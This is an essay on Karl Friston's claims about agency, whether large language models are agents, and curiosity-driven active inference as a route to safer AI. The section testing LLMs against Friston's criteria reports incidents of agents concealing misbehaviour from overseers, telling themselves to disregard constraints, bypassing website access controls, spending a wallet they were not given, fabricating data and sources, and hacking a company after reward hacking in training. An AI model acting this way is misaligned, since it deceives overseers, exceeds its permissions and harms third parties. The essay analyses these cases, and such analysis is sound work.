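# Karl Friston's public statements on AI agency, large language models and AI safety

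## Who is Karl Friston, and what does he mean by an agent?

Karl Friston is a British neuroscientist and psychiatrist at University College London. He became known for his work in brain imaging, where he invented statistical parametric mapping and voxel-based morphometry, which find differences in brain scans, and dynamic causal modelling, which estimates how brain regions influence one another. In 2016 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar ranked him the world's most influential neuroscientist, according to the biography accompanying Friston and Sobrado's interview *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (2026). His best-known theoretical work is the free energy principle, a mathematical description of anything that persists in a changing world, and active inference, which applies that principle to perception, learning and action. Since 2020 he has used both to argue publicly that large language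 models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, are not agents, and that safe artificial agents would need a form of curiosity. He has also held posts at VERSES and Stanhope AI, companies that sell active inference.

The free energy principle grew out of Friston's imaging statistics. Scientists have to infer neural events from brain scans because nobody can observe those events directly. According to the University of Wollongong's *‘Life hates surprises’*, Friston came to think that the procedure he used to do this, called minimising free energy, might also describe how a brain infers the outside world from sensory input.

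In *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*, an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Friston described watching woodlice in a garden as a small boy. They kept ending up under stones and bits of wood, as if they were looking for shade. Then it occurred to him that woodlice that simply move faster when the sun warms them would also end up in the shade, without any purpose. Throughout his later statements about agency, he distinguishes having a purpose from only appearing to have one.

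### The free energy principle

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" This reverses the approach of many theories in biology, which set out what a thing must do in order to exist. By "exist", Friston and his colleagues mean keep returning to a characteristic range of states. A living human body, for instance, stays near 37 degrees. A thing that keeps to such a range will rarely encounter conditions that are improbable for its kind.

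A brain receives sensory data but cannot directly observe the causes of those data in its surroundings. A generative model is a probabilistic description of how these hidden causes produce the data. It specifies how likely each cause is to begin with and how likely the data would be given that cause. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data under the whole model. Statisticians call that probability the model's evidence, so low surprise means high evidence. This is why Friston often describes living things as gathering evidence for their own existence.

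To calculate surprise exactly, a system would have to add up the contribution of every possible hidden cause, which is out of the question for anything as complicated as a real environment. Variational free energy is a quantity that a system can calculate and that never falls below the surprise. In a simplified form, for hidden causes η and sensory data s, it is

$$F=\underbrace{D_{KL}[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta)]}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(s\mid\eta)]}_{\text{accuracy}}=D_{KL}[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid s)]-\ln p(s)\;\geq\;-\ln p(s)$$

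Here p(η) is the prior, the probability of each cause before the data arrive, and p(s | η) is the probability of the data given a cause. The system's current belief is q(η), a probability distribution over the causes, and p(η | s) is the belief that Bayes' rule would yield. 𝔼 with the subscript q is an average weighted by the current belief. D with the subscript KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F cannot drop below −ln p(s), the surprise. Complexity is therefore how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the data.

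A small example shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose a noise comes from the kitchen at night, and the sleeper's model allows two causes, the cat (prior probability 0.9) and a burglar (0.1). The cat would make such a noise with probability 0.2, a burglar with probability 0.6. The noise has an overall probability of 0.24 and a surprise of 1.43. Bayes' rule gives 75% for the cat and 25% for the burglar, and a sleeper with exactly that belief also has a free energy of 1.43. A more nervous sleeper, who gives each cause 50%, gains accuracy (−1.06 instead of −1.33) because a burglar explains the noise better. But complexity rises from 0.09 to 0.51, and free energy rises to 1.57.

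The name "free energy" comes from physics, where an equation of the same form gives the energy available for work. In Friston's version, the entropy is that of beliefs rather than molecules.

A system can reduce free energy either by revising its belief to fit the data, which is perception, or by acting so that the data come to fit the belief. Carroll suggested to Friston that to move a hand, the brain in effect gets the hand's position wrong and then moves it to where the brain believed it was. Friston accepted this description without correction. Reflexes in the spinal cord move the hand by cancelling the mismatch between the sensations the brain predicts and those that arrive from the muscles.

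All of this presupposes a boundary between the thing and everything else, which Friston describes using a term from statistics, the Markov blanket. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the world into external states, internal states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states influence, and active states, which internal states influence. In a single cell, the surface membrane corresponds to the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it to the active states. External and internal states affect each other only through the blanket, so anyone who knew the blanket's full history would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Under certain conditions, it follows mathematically from this separation that there is an internal state corresponding to a belief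 about the external states.

Friston and colleagues say an observer can conclude only that the inside looks as if it were inferring the outside, because the observer has access to the blanket and never to what lies behind it.

### From thermostats to agents

A thermostat fits the description quite well. One can treat its set temperature as a prior belief, the gap between that and the measured temperature as a prediction error, and the boiler as its means of action. Friston said as much to Carroll. He put viruses in the same class, describing them as very good at persisting, with "all the mechanical finesse of a thermostat", but unable to plan. He guessed that perhaps 99% of human physiology is also of this kind.

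The generative model of a creature that plans also includes the consequences of actions it has not yet taken. The creature can imagine several courses of action but carry out only one, so it has to choose. For Friston, an agent is essentially a system that chooses among possible futures using a model of what its own actions would bring about. In the 2026 interview with Friston and Sobrado as joint authors, he describes a minimal sense of agency as the ability to "model the consequences of my action and select amongst possible actions". This definition is narrower than the everyday one. For example, a thermostat acts on the world to reach a target, but it is not an agent by Friston's definition.

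*Path integrals* turns the idea into a condition on how a system's parts influence one another. Friston and colleagues call anything with a Markov blanket a "particle", and build up to agents by adding requirements. The particle must have active states, since otherwise nothing that happens inside it could show on the outside. It must be large enough for random fluctuations to average out, so that it responds to the world systematically. It must also be "strange", meaning that its active states do not directly influence its internal states.

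The last requirement means that the inside of a strange thing learns about its own actions only through its senses. When an arm moves, for example, the system sees the arm and feels its joints, and must infer the movement as one of the hidden causes of those sensations, along with causes in the outside world. In the notation above, the belief q(η) about the outside world becomes q(η, a), which also covers the thing's own actions a. Such a system needs prior beliefs about how it acts. Friston supplies them through expected free energy, which scores a course of action by how well its likely outcomes match the system's preferences and how much uncertainty it would resolve.

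They illustrate this with a fish that, to an observer, appears to hunt for particles of food. On the strange-thing description, the fish believes that it is "propelled through water in a fortuitous and benevolent way" that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its movements make the belief come true. A strange thing can therefore behave like an agent without knowing that it is one. It would need a deeper model, with beliefs about its own beliefs, to recognise itself as the author of its actions. In the interview with Sobrado, Friston ties this self-recognition to subjective experience, and to the problem of telling "I did that" from "you did that" in a world with other creatures like oneself.

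In one of the paper's simulations, an artificial eye examines a picture of a face, with three hypotheses about it (upright, inverted or rotated) and no preferred outcome. Over eight eye movements, it looks wherever the model predicts it will gain the most information, and it skips the spot it has just inspected because little information remains there. The equations can therefore produce behaviour that looks like deliberate search, but the researchers wrote the hypotheses and the model themselves, so the simulation does not establish whether a given animal or machine works the same way.

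Friston has given two answers about where agency begins, and they are not entirely consistent. When Carroll asked at what point in evolution planning appeared, Friston compared the question to asking how many grains make a pile of sand. He said that even a thermostat has a minimal notion of the next instant if one describes it by how fast its errors are changing. In 2026, however, he told Sobrado that there were "clear divides" between agents and things like thermostats, viruses and small insects. Part of the discrepancy comes from the definition, which combines a yes-or-no criterion, whether active states feed directly back into internal ones, with a matter of degree, how far ahead a model predicts. *Path integrals* leaves that horizon deliberately vague.

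### Viruses, firms and planets

Friston has returned to such borderline cases on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI. He first appeared on 13 December 2020, in *#033 Prof. Karl Friston* (2020), with the hosts Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar and Connor Leahy, who had co-founded the open-source AI group EleutherAI. Judging by the episode's chapter headings, they pressed him on whether intelligence requires anything beyond prediction, how a system should balance accuracy against flexibility, whether false beliefs can be useful, and what happens when a Markov blanket has fuzzy edges. According to another heading, the principle does not explain the origin of the systems it describes. That is a fair limit, since the principle starts from the assumption that the system exists. When Carroll asked whether minimising free energy helps to explain how life began, Friston answered, "You're taking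 me out of my comfort zone now."

He returned to Machine Learning Street Talk in 2022 for *#67 Prof. KARL FRISTON 2.0*, which has chapters on fuzzy boundaries again, emergence, consciousness in computers and free will. In another episode, he joined his co-author Maxwell Ramstead and Christopher Buckley to discuss autopoietic enactivism, which defines living things by their capacity to produce and maintain themselves.

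In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Karl Friston* (10 September 2025), Scarfe and Duggar spent more than twenty minutes discussing the scale of intelligence with Friston. According to the show's own summary, they debated whether intelligence is everywhere, even in a virus or a plant, or requires a certain complexity, and whether a corporation or the whole planet might have it. Friston proposed a "Goldilocks zone", with no intelligence at the scale of atoms or of planets and solar systems, and plenty in between. He also distinguished intelligence from consciousness, according to the summary, and doubted that present computers could support consciousness.

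His other work suggests reasons for both limits. Random fluctuations swamp very small things, so a strange thing has to be big enough to average them out. As for very large things, he told Carroll that orbiting planets follow simple, repetitive paths, without wandering through many different states as a living creature does. When Carroll asked whether a hurricane has a Markov blanket, Friston replied that people had asked him the same question about Gaia, the Earth considered as one organism. "No, it doesn't," he said. "That's very irritating." He said that candle flames don't have one either, and called the problem an outstanding challenge, since a flame keeps a recognisable character while the matter in it changes. He wondered whether a blanket might be able to renew itself.

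Being the right size can at most be a precondition for agency, since a stone is also middle-sized. Whether a firm or a plant is an agent still depends on whether it models the results of its own possible actions and selects among them, and the Goldilocks proposal leaves that open.

### Can the principle be wrong?

Friston's formula covers cells, people and thermostats alike, which raises the suspicion that it would cover anything. He gave the last interview in *AI and Agency*, a series on the philosophy blog Brains, to its editor, Majid D. Beni. In the first comment under the interview, Wolfgang Stegemann argues at length that one can redescribe any observation after the fact as free energy minimisation, and that "a framework that accommodates all possible outcomes explains none". He considers it circular to say that organisms survive because they minimise free energy, since survival is already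 part of the definition. He also complains that the theory takes an organism's preferences for granted without explaining where they come from.

Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" in the opening lines of *Made simpler*, and concede that as a piece of mathematics it cannot be falsified. Friston told Sobrado that it is a principle in the physicist's sense rather than a theory, like Hamilton's principle of least action, from which one can derive the path of a moving body. Millidge (2020) expands on the comparison in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle*, explaining that least action yields laws of motion only after someone supplies a Lagrangian, the function that characterises the particular system. Ramstead went further on the podcast, which Ryo transcribed in *The Physics of Survival*, and said that one would no more test such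 a principle by experiment than one would test calculus.

The generative model is the part that can be tested. Friston and colleagues say that the principle of least action does not teach anyone to throw a ball, but a physicist can use it to simulate a particular throw. Similarly, a researcher who specifies a generative model for a person, an animal or a machine commits to a specific theory that can fail.

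Stegemann calls this distinction a deflection. That seems too strong, because researchers can compare rival models of the same behaviour and reject the worse ones, but the criticism has some merit. Friston described to Carroll adjusting a model's parameters until the simulation matches the brain data. Such a match is weak support unless the model also does well on data not used in the fitting. The failure of any one model also doesn't count against the principle, because another model can always replace it.

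If the free energy principle applies to both a thermostat and a person, it cannot distinguish between them. They differ in their generative models, and saying that a machine has or lacks such a model is an empirical hypothesis about that machine. Engineers are better placed to test this than neuroscientists, because they can inspect every number inside a computer program. But they must still decide which of those numbers count as internal, sensory or active, and whether the machine is the trained network, the program that runs it, or the whole system with its tools and memory. Friston can use the principle to explain what he means when he denies that language models are agents, but the evidence for that claim has to come from the models.

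## Are large language models agents by Friston's test?

Friston made his claim most clearly in August 2025, in *Karl's Corner* (2025), a VERSES interview series. He said that language models can predict what comes next, "but this is not under their control". To be an agent, a model would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, "actually issue the prompts". He applied this to all large language models because he thinks their generative models don't include the consequences of their own actions.

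He had already made a similar argument in StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl Friston*, an interview from about 2024. The host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked what right anyone has to deny that a language model is intelligent if nobody can tell the difference, and complained that people always insist that humans are special. Friston conceded that ego plays a part, but replied that termites, bees and police officers all move and a language model doesn't. He said that a creature that moves has to choose which small part of the world to sample, whereas language models "are just given everything". He granted that these models also select in one sense, since their attention mechanism picks out parts of the preceding text to predict the next word. But he said they don't select what they learn from, as a two-year-old does when she plays with a ball. He added that if a language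 model isn't an agent, "then it can't be intelligent".

Friston and Riddhi Pitliya, an Oxford doctoral student who worked with him at VERSES, appeared in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Does AI Have Agency?*, released on 7 January 2024. The episode's description presents a broader view, in which agency follows naturally from minimising surprise, particularly in organisms that appear to plan many steps ahead.

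Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues make the scholarly version of the claim in *Generating meaning* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2024). They argue that an organism's generative model has to capture and control how its actions affect its senses, because the organism's life depends on it. The organism can therefore test its model by intervening in the world, which they consider essential to genuine understanding. They say that generative AI learns only passive models.

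The claim became stronger in July 2026, when Prakash and Friston wrote in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine* that a chatbot "has no notion that its output has any consequence", and that AI based on language models never will. They also say that its world model never updates, and that in fact it has no world model. Friston put his name to the essay, but it refers to him in the third person, so some of the wording may come from Ayush Prakash, a writer who works for a company with a different approach to AI.

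Together, these statements contain five requirements: choosing one's own data, modelling the consequences of one's actions, representing uncertainty, learning from what happens, and having something at stake. The definition of agency Friston gave Sobrado requires only a model of consequences and a choice among possible actions.

It also matters which system one tests. A language model on its own takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an LLM agent, some of the output is commands, such as a web search or code to run. Other software carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can go on for a long time. In a statement quoted in blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI described an internal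 model designed to work autonomously "for very long periods of time". That model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem.

### Choosing what to look at

LLM agents literally issue prompts. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that left notes for its own later work while OpenAI was training it, instructing itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances. In another case, several agents found other sources to listen to without being told to. They turned an internal software repository into a message board, read one another's notes and acted on them.

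By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 such cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in one of them, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent, which had not been given all its information, found a way around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed figures.

Friston could reply that a person still set the task, so each search served someone else's question. The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a similar but more general argument in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He says that AI agents currently act for purposes others impose on them, even when they pursue goals their developers didn't want, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea doesn't think this difference depends on biology, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems are moving towards having their own purposes.

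Shea may well be right, but Friston's 2025 requirement is weaker than having one's own purposes. An employee who takes assignments from a manager still decides where to look and whom to ask. LLM agents also make these decisions, so they meet Friston's requirement while they are running.

### Modelling consequences

Some of OpenAI's cases are hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that these systems have no notion of consequences. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes advising its future self to "be transparent only if asked" and not to mention a potential concern. According to Forlini, OpenAI said the goal was to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. Such notes make sense only if there will be later work and an overseer would object to what they hide.

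In June 2026 a model from the same family needed to make a payment to complete a test, and it used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't provided. Forlini reports that the model wrote about the question of permission in its reasoning, noted that the wallet was public and that anyone could steal the money, and later described the funds as "effectively abandoned". *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These cases show that the OpenAI incidents aren't isolated, though a collection of known incidents can't establish how common such behaviour is.

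A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what goes on inside it. Human writing has many examples of people talking themselves into things, and a model could reproduce that pattern without weighing anything. Anthropic therefore first establishes what a model did, then asks why. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, or it may have recognised that the action was harmful and taken it anyway.

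Friston's stronger reply concerns how the system works. An active inference agent scores possible courses of action before it picks one, whereas a language model only computes the next token. If the model writes out three options and compares them, the comparison takes place in the text, through a loop built around a predictor, so the model has arguably learned to imitate planning without actually planning.

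*The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a theory of agency from active inference as an architecture for building intelligent systems. This reply conflates the two. A language model clearly doesn't have the architecture, but Friston's definition of an agent belongs to the theory, which doesn't specify where an agent has to compare futures. If the options a model writes down affect what it does next, they are part of its planning. Researchers can test this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the action changes too.

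In Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), Jeff Beck argued that there is no structural mathematical difference between an agent and a rock, since both carry out policies that turn inputs into outputs. If he is right, behaviour alone can't show whether a system plans, and one has to look inside it to find out.

The essay's weakest claim is that language models have no world model at all. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, point out that language reflects the world, so a network that predicts text well has to model some of what the text is about. They cite research that found such a model emerging. How well a language model represents the effects of its *own* actions is less clear, because most of its training text records what people did. That part of Friston's claim remains in dispute, although the concealment cases are evidence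 against it.

### Representing uncertainty

Friston told VERSES that an efficient system has to quantify and store its uncertainty. According to the notes for his appearance on another podcast, No Way Out, language models do not encode uncertainty, cannot plan over counterfactual futures and therefore cannot truly act.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because a language model does output probabilities, though they are probabilities of words. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "The" 0.2, and an answer that begins with "The" may still name Canberra. Friston means uncertainty about the causes behind the data, like the sleeper's doubt about the cat and the burglar. He also wants the system to use that uncertainty to decide what to find out next.

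One of the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board came close to this. It read that other agents had found a task impossible, called this "significant evidence" and concluded that its own answer was probably incomplete. Other agents did worse. One failed to find earnings figures for a California county and made some up. Another had solved a problem with code, but the instructions asked for a web source, so it uploaded a file and cited that. Both agents invented something only after failing to find what the task required, which suggests that they registered the gap and then covered it up.

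Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation for more ordinary falsehoods. They ask the reader to imagine hearing only scraps of conversation that jump at random between years, places and speakers. A speaker who says "And she drew her sword" might be describing the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a listener trying to predict the next words has to allow for all three. A system that learns from such material has no fixed point of view from which to tell fact from fiction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving models training documents in a more orderly way and marking which words came from the model and which from the user.

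The proper test is whether a system is calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it gives 70% confidence are true. A few remarks in an agent's notes can't establish that. How well LLM agents represent uncertainty in Friston's sense is therefore an open question, but the flat denial that they represent it at all is too strong.

### Learning from what happens

Prakash and Friston say that a machine that has read their essay "is exactly what it was before". They also give the example of an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian and doesn't hesitate the next time. Their claim is fairly accurate for a single conversation with a language model, because developers usually leave a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, unchanged after training.

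Within a run, however, agents respond to what happens. The agent at the government website tried something else when the site blocked it. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit compared this to a short-term memory that isn't stored. An agent can extend the memory beyond one run by leaving notes for itself.

The weights change during reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behavior earns a good score. The model's own actions produce the data it learns from, so it learns from their consequences. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued that this training may explain why OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Automated graders had probably missed successful cheating in earlier training and rewarded it, which made the agents more likely to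 cheat again.

The essay's "never" describes how companies usually run these models, but they could keep training a model while people use it. Friston's definition of an agent also doesn't require lasting learning. For example, a person who can no longer form long-term memories still chooses among possible actions.

### The missing loop

Kulveit and his co-authors start from Friston's own theory and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their reading, training on text is a language model's perception. The network receives data, predicts it and adjusts itself to reduce the error. The model also acts on the world through its outputs, which are the active states of its Markov blanket, when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software or pick up ideas from them. In 2023 it lacked a quick way to perceive the results. When a person moves a hand, what they see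 changes immediately, but a new generation of a language model came along only about once a year, and the effects of the previous one mostly didn't feed into its training. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think the gulf that *Generating meaning* describes between passive AI and living things is less fundamental than it looks.

They expected the loop to tighten in several ways. Text by one model would end up in the training data of the next, companies would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and eventually a model might learn continuously from users' responses. They predicted that this would make models more like agents and more aware of themselves. To illustrate, Kulveit told Filan that someone who sees the world only through hundreds of security cameras may have trouble working out which person on the screens is them, and that the easiest way to find out is to wave.

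Filan asked why ordinary text generation doesn't close the loop, since a model reads each token it has just produced. Kulveit agreed that it does in a way, but said the result doesn't feed back into what the model learns. Most of a model's deeper understanding comes from the initial training on text, which lacks the loop. He guessed that it would be hard to get causality right afterwards.

Since then the loop has closed much further, mainly through tools and reinforcement learning. The 2023 paper had counted such training as only a minimal version of this loop. An agent that runs code sees the result immediately, and during training the score changes its weights. Some of OpenAI's models even acted on live websites during training, until the company cut off their access. Most models still don't learn continuously from everyday use.

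The prediction that language models would become more like agents has held up well, but the proposed mechanism has less support. Kulveit and colleagues thought that a drive to change the world could arise purely from minimising prediction error, without anyone intending it. They also expected developers to make models more like agents for commercial reasons, and developers did so by giving models tools and rewarding them for completing tasks. That simpler explanation fits OpenAI's incidents at least as well.

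### Having something at stake

Kulveit told Filan that a system that only minimised prediction error would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The theory treats human preferences as beliefs that evolution has fixed. A body that "believes" it is at 37 degrees, and can't revise that belief, has to warm itself when it gets cold. Training on text doesn't give a language model fixed beliefs like this, though Kulveit thought that later training might fix some beliefs about how a helpful assistant would talk. Filan pointed out that people had undone the safety training of very large models for less than $100, so those beliefs are unlikely to be as firmly fixed as the human ones. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism is quite different in humans.

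The Montréal Review essay calls for systems that not only have preferences but also "pay the price themselves" when they are wrong. Other researchers who study the body's role in thinking hold similar views. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that language models fail the conditions for autonomous agency set by embodied theories of mind. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) uses active inference to explain why people still see agency in chatbots. It argues that until recently only vulnerable creatures that had to keep themselves alive could hold a fluent conversation, so the human brain treats fluency as a sign of such a creature, even when people know a chatbot isn't one.

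These authors are right that a language model doesn't have to keep itself alive. Whether that disqualifies it as an agent depends on how we define agency. If agency requires a self-maintaining body, nothing an LLM agent does could count as evidence of agency.

The requirement would also be a problem for Friston's own plans for artificial agents. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own. It then considers the objection that such a system might only be a *model* of autonomy, and that real autonomy might need a material body. If this objection applies to a language model, it applies equally to an active inference program running on the same computer.

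*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents a dilemma for embodied theories, whose proponents had long held that only something with the perspective of a living being could use language as competently as large language models now do. Either the models can make sense of things without a living body, or using language this well never required making sense of things. Friston could accept the second option and still deny that the models are agents, but he could then no longer argue that there are things they will be unable to do because they have nothing at stake.

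### Consciousness and mortal computation

Friston also doubts that present computers could be conscious, as he said on Machine Learning Street Talk in 2025, but that is a separate question from whether they are agents. He told Sobrado that agency is necessary for subjective experience but not sufficient, because the agent must also recognise itself as the one acting. On StarTalk he said that bees have experiences and plans but probably not self-awareness. By his account, then, an LLM agent could meet the definition of agency without being conscious.

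One possible reason for the doubt is mortal computation, meaning computation that cannot be separated from the physical body that performs it. What a brain has learned is bound up with its particular cells and dies with them, but anyone who has a language model's weights can copy them to another machine and run the model there. "Its software is immortal," Prakash and Friston write, and they conclude that the model is under no pressure to adapt to the world or its users. That doesn't follow, because a company will retrain or withdraw a model that serves its users badly. The model is therefore under pressure to adapt, although it doesn't have to do so to stay alive.

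Whether immortal software could be conscious depends on whether experience requires a particular kind of matter, and Friston's answers to Sobrado support both views. Sobrado asked whether Friston's account of experience was just an elaborate form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Friston said yes, but added that the free energy principle itself is neutral on the matter. If functionalism is right, the right generative model should be enough for consciousness on any hardware. Later in the interview, Friston said that, if he had to choose, subjective experience is identical to the physical activity of the brain. A computer running the same model would have different physical activity. His answers leave it unclear whether he thinks a conscious machine would need a new kind of hardware or only a better model.

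## Why does Friston expect curious agents to be safer?

Friston's case for curious machines is clearest in his July 2026 essay with Prakash. They ask whether readers would trust a large language model to drive their children to school. They assume people would want a driver that cares about the children and other road users, and that asks the right questions when it is unsure. They say building one would require "replacing reinforcement learning with active inference". They reject the idea that anyone can train an AI, a child or a pet to be caring and curious. Instead, they argue, the system should track its uncertainty, predict the consequences of its possible actions, and favour those that would reduce that uncertainty. They expect such a system to be curious about other road users, and say we will know it has arrived "when your AI starts prompting you".

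### How curiosity enters the score

Active inference turns this recipe into a number, the expected free energy of a policy. Variational free energy scores a belief against data that have already arrived, while expected free energy scores a course of action by the data it would probably bring. In the form that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, consider most important, it is

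$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\,D_{KL}\big[q(\eta\mid o)\,\|\,q(\eta\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Here π is the policy, o is an outcome the agent might observe, and 𝔼 is an average over the outcomes it predicts. The preference p̃(o) is a probability, because active inference treats what an agent wants as what it expects to find. Its logarithm is close to zero for a strongly preferred outcome and very negative for one the agent considers very unlikely. The second term, the epistemic value that Friston calls curiosity, measures how far an outcome would move the agent's belief about the hidden causes η. Both terms have a minus sign, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest score.

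Suppose a self-driving car approaches a parked van (the numbers here are invented). Its model gives a probability of 0.5 that a child is behind the van and about to step out. The designer has set preferences of 0.7 for passing on time, 0.2999 for passing late and 0.0001 for a collision, but none over what the car merely sees. If the car drives on, it either hits the child or passes on time. If it waits until any child would have gone, it passes late without finding out whether one was there. If it slows down to look, it passes equally late but does find out.

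| Policy | Expected log preference | Information gain | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −4.78 | 0.69 | 4.09 |
| Wait without looking | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Slow down and look | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The gain of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which is the information gained by settling a fifty-fifty question, measured in units called nats. The agent looks instead of waiting only because it is curious.

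But driving on earns the same 0.69, since a collision also reveals that a child was there. The agent's preferences keep it from driving on. If the designer changes them to 0.7 for a collision, 0.2999 for passing on time and 0.0001 for passing late, driving on scores 0.09 and looking scores 8.52. The agent then drives on, even though it is exactly as curious as before.

Even the first set of preferences is dangerous. Because driving on and looking are equally informative, the agent drives on whenever it estimates the chance that a child is there at below about 10%. To get the agent to look when the chance is one in ten thousand, the designer would have to set the collision preference to a number with more than 3,600 zeros after the decimal point, or give punctuality much less weight.

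### Does curiosity require active inference?

A reinforcement learning designer could give the car rewards of −0.36 for passing on time, −1.20 for passing late and −9.21 for a collision, which are the logarithms of the original preferences. If the designer added a bonus equal to the information gain, the car would rank the three policies in the same order. Millidge and colleagues point out that researchers have regularly proposed such bonuses for reinforcement learning. Advocates of active inference reply that those bonuses are ad hoc, whereas curiosity follows naturally from their theory.

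Millidge and colleagues dispute that curiosity follows from minimising free energy. The usual argument is that a system that minimises free energy now must also expect to minimise it later, and so must choose policies with low expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues extended the ordinary formula into the future while preserving its two main properties: it measures how far beliefs are from the model, and it never falls below the surprise. The resulting formula, the free energy of the future, penalises information gain, so an agent that minimises it pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible. Ordinary free energy similarly penalises a belief for moving away from the prior. Subtracting the information gain from the new quantity gives expected free energy, so on this account curiosity is there "by construction". They then proposed a third formula, based on the gap between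 the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which makes the agent curious again.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues argue that any behaviour that fits physically sound assumptions about how large biological agents interact with the world will combine exploring with pursuing preferences. If they are right, this explains why animals are curious, but an engineer can still write a program that is not curious.

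More recent work derives curiosity from ordinary free energy by changing the agent's model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) adds terms called epistemic priors to the generative model, so that minimising ordinary free energy amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity term. According to *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025), these priors favour actions that resolve ambiguity, informative states, and observations from which the agent can learn about its model's parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) applies the method to agents that are still learning those parameters. The derivation works, but someone still has to add the epistemic priors, so the choice that Millidge and colleagues found in the formula has moved to the model.

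In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use Friston's framework to measure risk in simulated traffic. They suggest that the free energy formula that discourages exploration may suit safety-critical applications better, because designers there want as little unexpected behaviour as possible. They would therefore consider leaving curiosity out for cars, Friston's own example, but keep it for fields such as research, corporate strategy and entertainment.

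### Curiosity beyond what the task needs

A good planner often seeks information even without a bonus for doing so. Suppose the car can look behind the van quickly enough to still pass on time if the road is clear. Looking then makes the car late only half the time. The average penalty for looking is 0.78, lower than the 1.20 for waiting, even without counting information gain. The bonus makes a difference when the information doesn't serve the agent's preferences, or when the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to see that it will. The bonus is an advantage in the second case, since a driver who learns how a junction works today may need to know it next month.

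The first case is a risk. Learning which of 1,000 equally likely possibilities is true is worth about 6.9 nats, so an agent would accept an outcome up to 1,000 times less preferred to learn this. A household assistant curious about its owner might read her private messages. If its preferences covered only outcomes such as finished chores, the score would not penalize this.

Exploration can also increase an agent's power. In *Active Inference*, a paper Friston co-wrote, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent in a T-shaped maze. It can go left or right, to find cheese or a shock, or it can first consult a cue. They measure its empowerment, meaning how much its actions can influence what it will observe. In their account, exploration increases empowerment, which enables more exploration. They conclude that as agents explore, governance has to move from constraining them externally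 to adjusting their prior preferences. On this view, people who deploy a curious agent increasingly depend on having got its preferences right.

### Whose preferences?

Prakash and Friston hope for machines that resemble people, whom they call "curious creatures who care about each other". A simulation shows that curiosity about others and care for them can come apart. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each agent predicts what its partner will do, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the partner's result counts in its own decision:

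$$G_{\text{social}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

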